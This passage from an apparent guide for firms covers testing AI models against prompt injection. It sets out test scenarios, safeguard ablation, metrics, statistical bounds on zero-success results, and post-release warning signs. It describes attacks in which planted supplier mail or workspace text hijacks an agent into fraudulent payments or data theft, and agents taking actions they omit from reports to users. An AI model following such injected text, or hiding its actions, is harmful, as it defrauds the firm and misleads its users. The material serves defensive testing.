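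The tester should also run each request in a short conversation and a long one, because Wei and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after 64 turns than after 10. A third version with a long but unrelated conversation would show whether length alone explains the difference. In some scenarios, the tester should replace coworkers' names in the workspace with job titles, as Wei and colleagues did.

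Tests should also vary the user's instruction. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o mini 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 43 to 64 percent when the user named the action. An instruction such as "Deal with routine supplier mail" is much closer to the first kind, so a test that uses only precise instructions would underestimate the risk.

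#### Switching off one safeguard at a time

The tester runs the scenarios with every safeguard on, with none on, and with each of the six kinds switched off in turn. The six kinds are limits on actions, sender checks, separation of outside text, provenance labels, peer checks and confirmation. If few attacks succeed with no safeguards on, the attacks are too weak to show what the safeguards add.

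Testing every combination isn't necessary. With all safeguards on, 60 scenarios, four senders and two lengths make 480 tests. Each of the other seven settings can run the 60 scenarios with one sender and one length, chosen so that the missing safeguard would have applied, which adds 420 tests. Running each test three times gives 2,700 runs.

A safeguard can be useful even if removing it doesn't change the test results, because another safeguard may stop the same attack. Testers should therefore log which safeguard stopped each attack and test some safeguards on their own.

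#### Harmless requests

The same contacts should also send ordinary requests, such as asking for an invoice's status. Some should contain instructions the assistant ought to follow, like a supplier's request to quote a purchase order number in replies. Others should report a real change of bank details, for which the correct result is a draft and a phone call. Ignoring the notice should count as a failure, even if no money is lost.

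*CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, includes 35 attacks and 10 harmless cases and reports no false alarms. But ten cases are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 26 percent. To show that its rate is below 3 percent, a firm would have to test about 100 different harmless requests without a false alarm.

#### Attacks that adapt

After the fixed scenarios, people who understand the safeguards should spend several days trying to get past them, revising their messages after each attempt. The firm should then test any fixes on attacks its developers have not seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after strengthening Claude Code's automatic checker. The improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but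 missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

### What to report

An attack can fail because the assistant resisted it, because software blocked it, or because the assistant did nothing, and a single success rate doesn't separate these causes. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, partly because it often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could measure its resistance properly.

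| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate for each sender, channel and conversation length | An average can hide one dangerous route |
| Share of scenarios where at least one try succeeded | Attackers can try again |
| Harmful actions the assistant attempted but software blocked | The model was fooled, and only the software prevented harm |
| Tasks completed with and without an attack | An attack can disrupt work without reaching its goal |
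| Harmless requests refused, blocked or left unfinished | Shows lost usefulness |
| Attacks the assistant reported to the user | Resisting silently leaves the firm unaware of the attack |
| Approvals requested per task | Reviewers have limited attention |

The results should include the number of tries and scenarios behind each percentage, and the versions of the model and software. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends examining the whole sequence of actions as well as the final state. If an assistant changes a supplier's bank details and later changes them back, checking only the final record would miss the mistake.

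### What zero successes in 720 tries can show

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, aimed at harms such as data theft and financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode, 42 attempts (5.83 percent) succeeded.

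Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 720 independent tries, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But the ten tries at each scenario use the same attack on the same task, so they may succeed or fail together. If all ten always have the same outcome, the test has only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4 percent.

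The 720 tries are probably equivalent to somewhere between 72 and 720 independent ones. If r is the correlation between tries at the same scenario, the equivalent number is about 720/(1 + 9r). A correlation of 0.5 would make it 131, for an upper bound of 2.3 percent. The correlation can't be estimated from the Claude results, because every try had the same outcome. It could be estimated from the GPT-5.6 Sol results if Trajectory Labs published them by scenario. Without that breakdown, the 42 successes might come from 42 scenarios that each worked once or from five that worked almost every time.

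One outside experiment suggests that such clustering is real. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes one scenario in which the injection succeeded in 6 of 10 tries against Opus 5 in auto mode. Hundreds more tries at the 72 original scenarios would not have uncovered it. A firm with a limited budget should therefore add scenarios rather than repeat the same ones. To support a claim that the success rate is below 1 percent, it needs about 300 different scenarios with no successful injection.

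Even these bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, so the results don't show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who had practised on them. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so it left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

The test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds for Claude. With the extra safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 tries, too few to measure an improvement. The safeguard's effect is much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with automatic review.

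Matched scenarios make such comparisons easier. Suppose a firm tests an attack in 60 scenarios, using a contact's name and then a stranger's in each. The attack works only with the contact's name in nine scenarios, only with the stranger's in one, and has the same result with both in the other 50. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The firm would have good evidence that familiarity matters, even from a fairly small test.

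### Signs of failure after release

An assistant's replies do not reliably show whether someone has hijacked it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants tried to take over AI agents without the users noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed to resist at least some of them. A firm should therefore compare the assistant's replies with the log of its tool calls.

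The following signs deserve investigation:

- The log contains an action that the assistant left out of its report to the user.
- Software blocks more calls than usual. The model may be falling for more attacks, or a new rule may be stopping ordinary work.
- Several requests cite approvals for which no record exists.
- The assistant drafts a change of bank details but doesn't notify anyone.
- Reviewers start approving requests much faster, or miss planted errors.
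- A supplier reports a missing payment or a reply it didn't expect.
- Alerts stop altogether. A harmless test message can show whether the alarms still work.

Permissions also tend to grow. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules would let almost any command run, and the share of users with one was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A monthly list of new standing permissions would help a firm notice when its staff are creating similar rules.

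When Anthropic reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions, it scored the severity of any harm separately from how clearly the user had asked for the action. A firm can use the same two scores, because a damaging action that the manager requested needs a different remedy from one prompted by a supplier's email. The firm should also review some sessions at random, because the flagged ones don't include failures the alarms missed.

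### When to test again

A new model version or framework needs the full set of tests, even if the developer describes it as safer. Smaller changes can matter too. The Trajectory Labs results that Anthropic published on August 7 were for versions available on July 17. By the time they were published, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer that could change the results.

When an assistant is given a new tool or channel, testers should check every new route by which text can reach it, including the tool's description. If the assistant gains access to a shared workspace, for example, they should place the four versions of each request there too. After a change to permissions, labelling rules or the confirmation card, they should rerun at least the scenarios that depend on what changed, along with the harmless requests.

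The firm should also retest after a successful attack, a near miss or a credible report of a new kind of fraud. It adds the new case to its scenarios, and several variations that the people fixing the problem don't see. If a false account number reached a payment request because a memory tool had dropped the number's label, the variations should include other tools that store text, such as calendars and shared notes.
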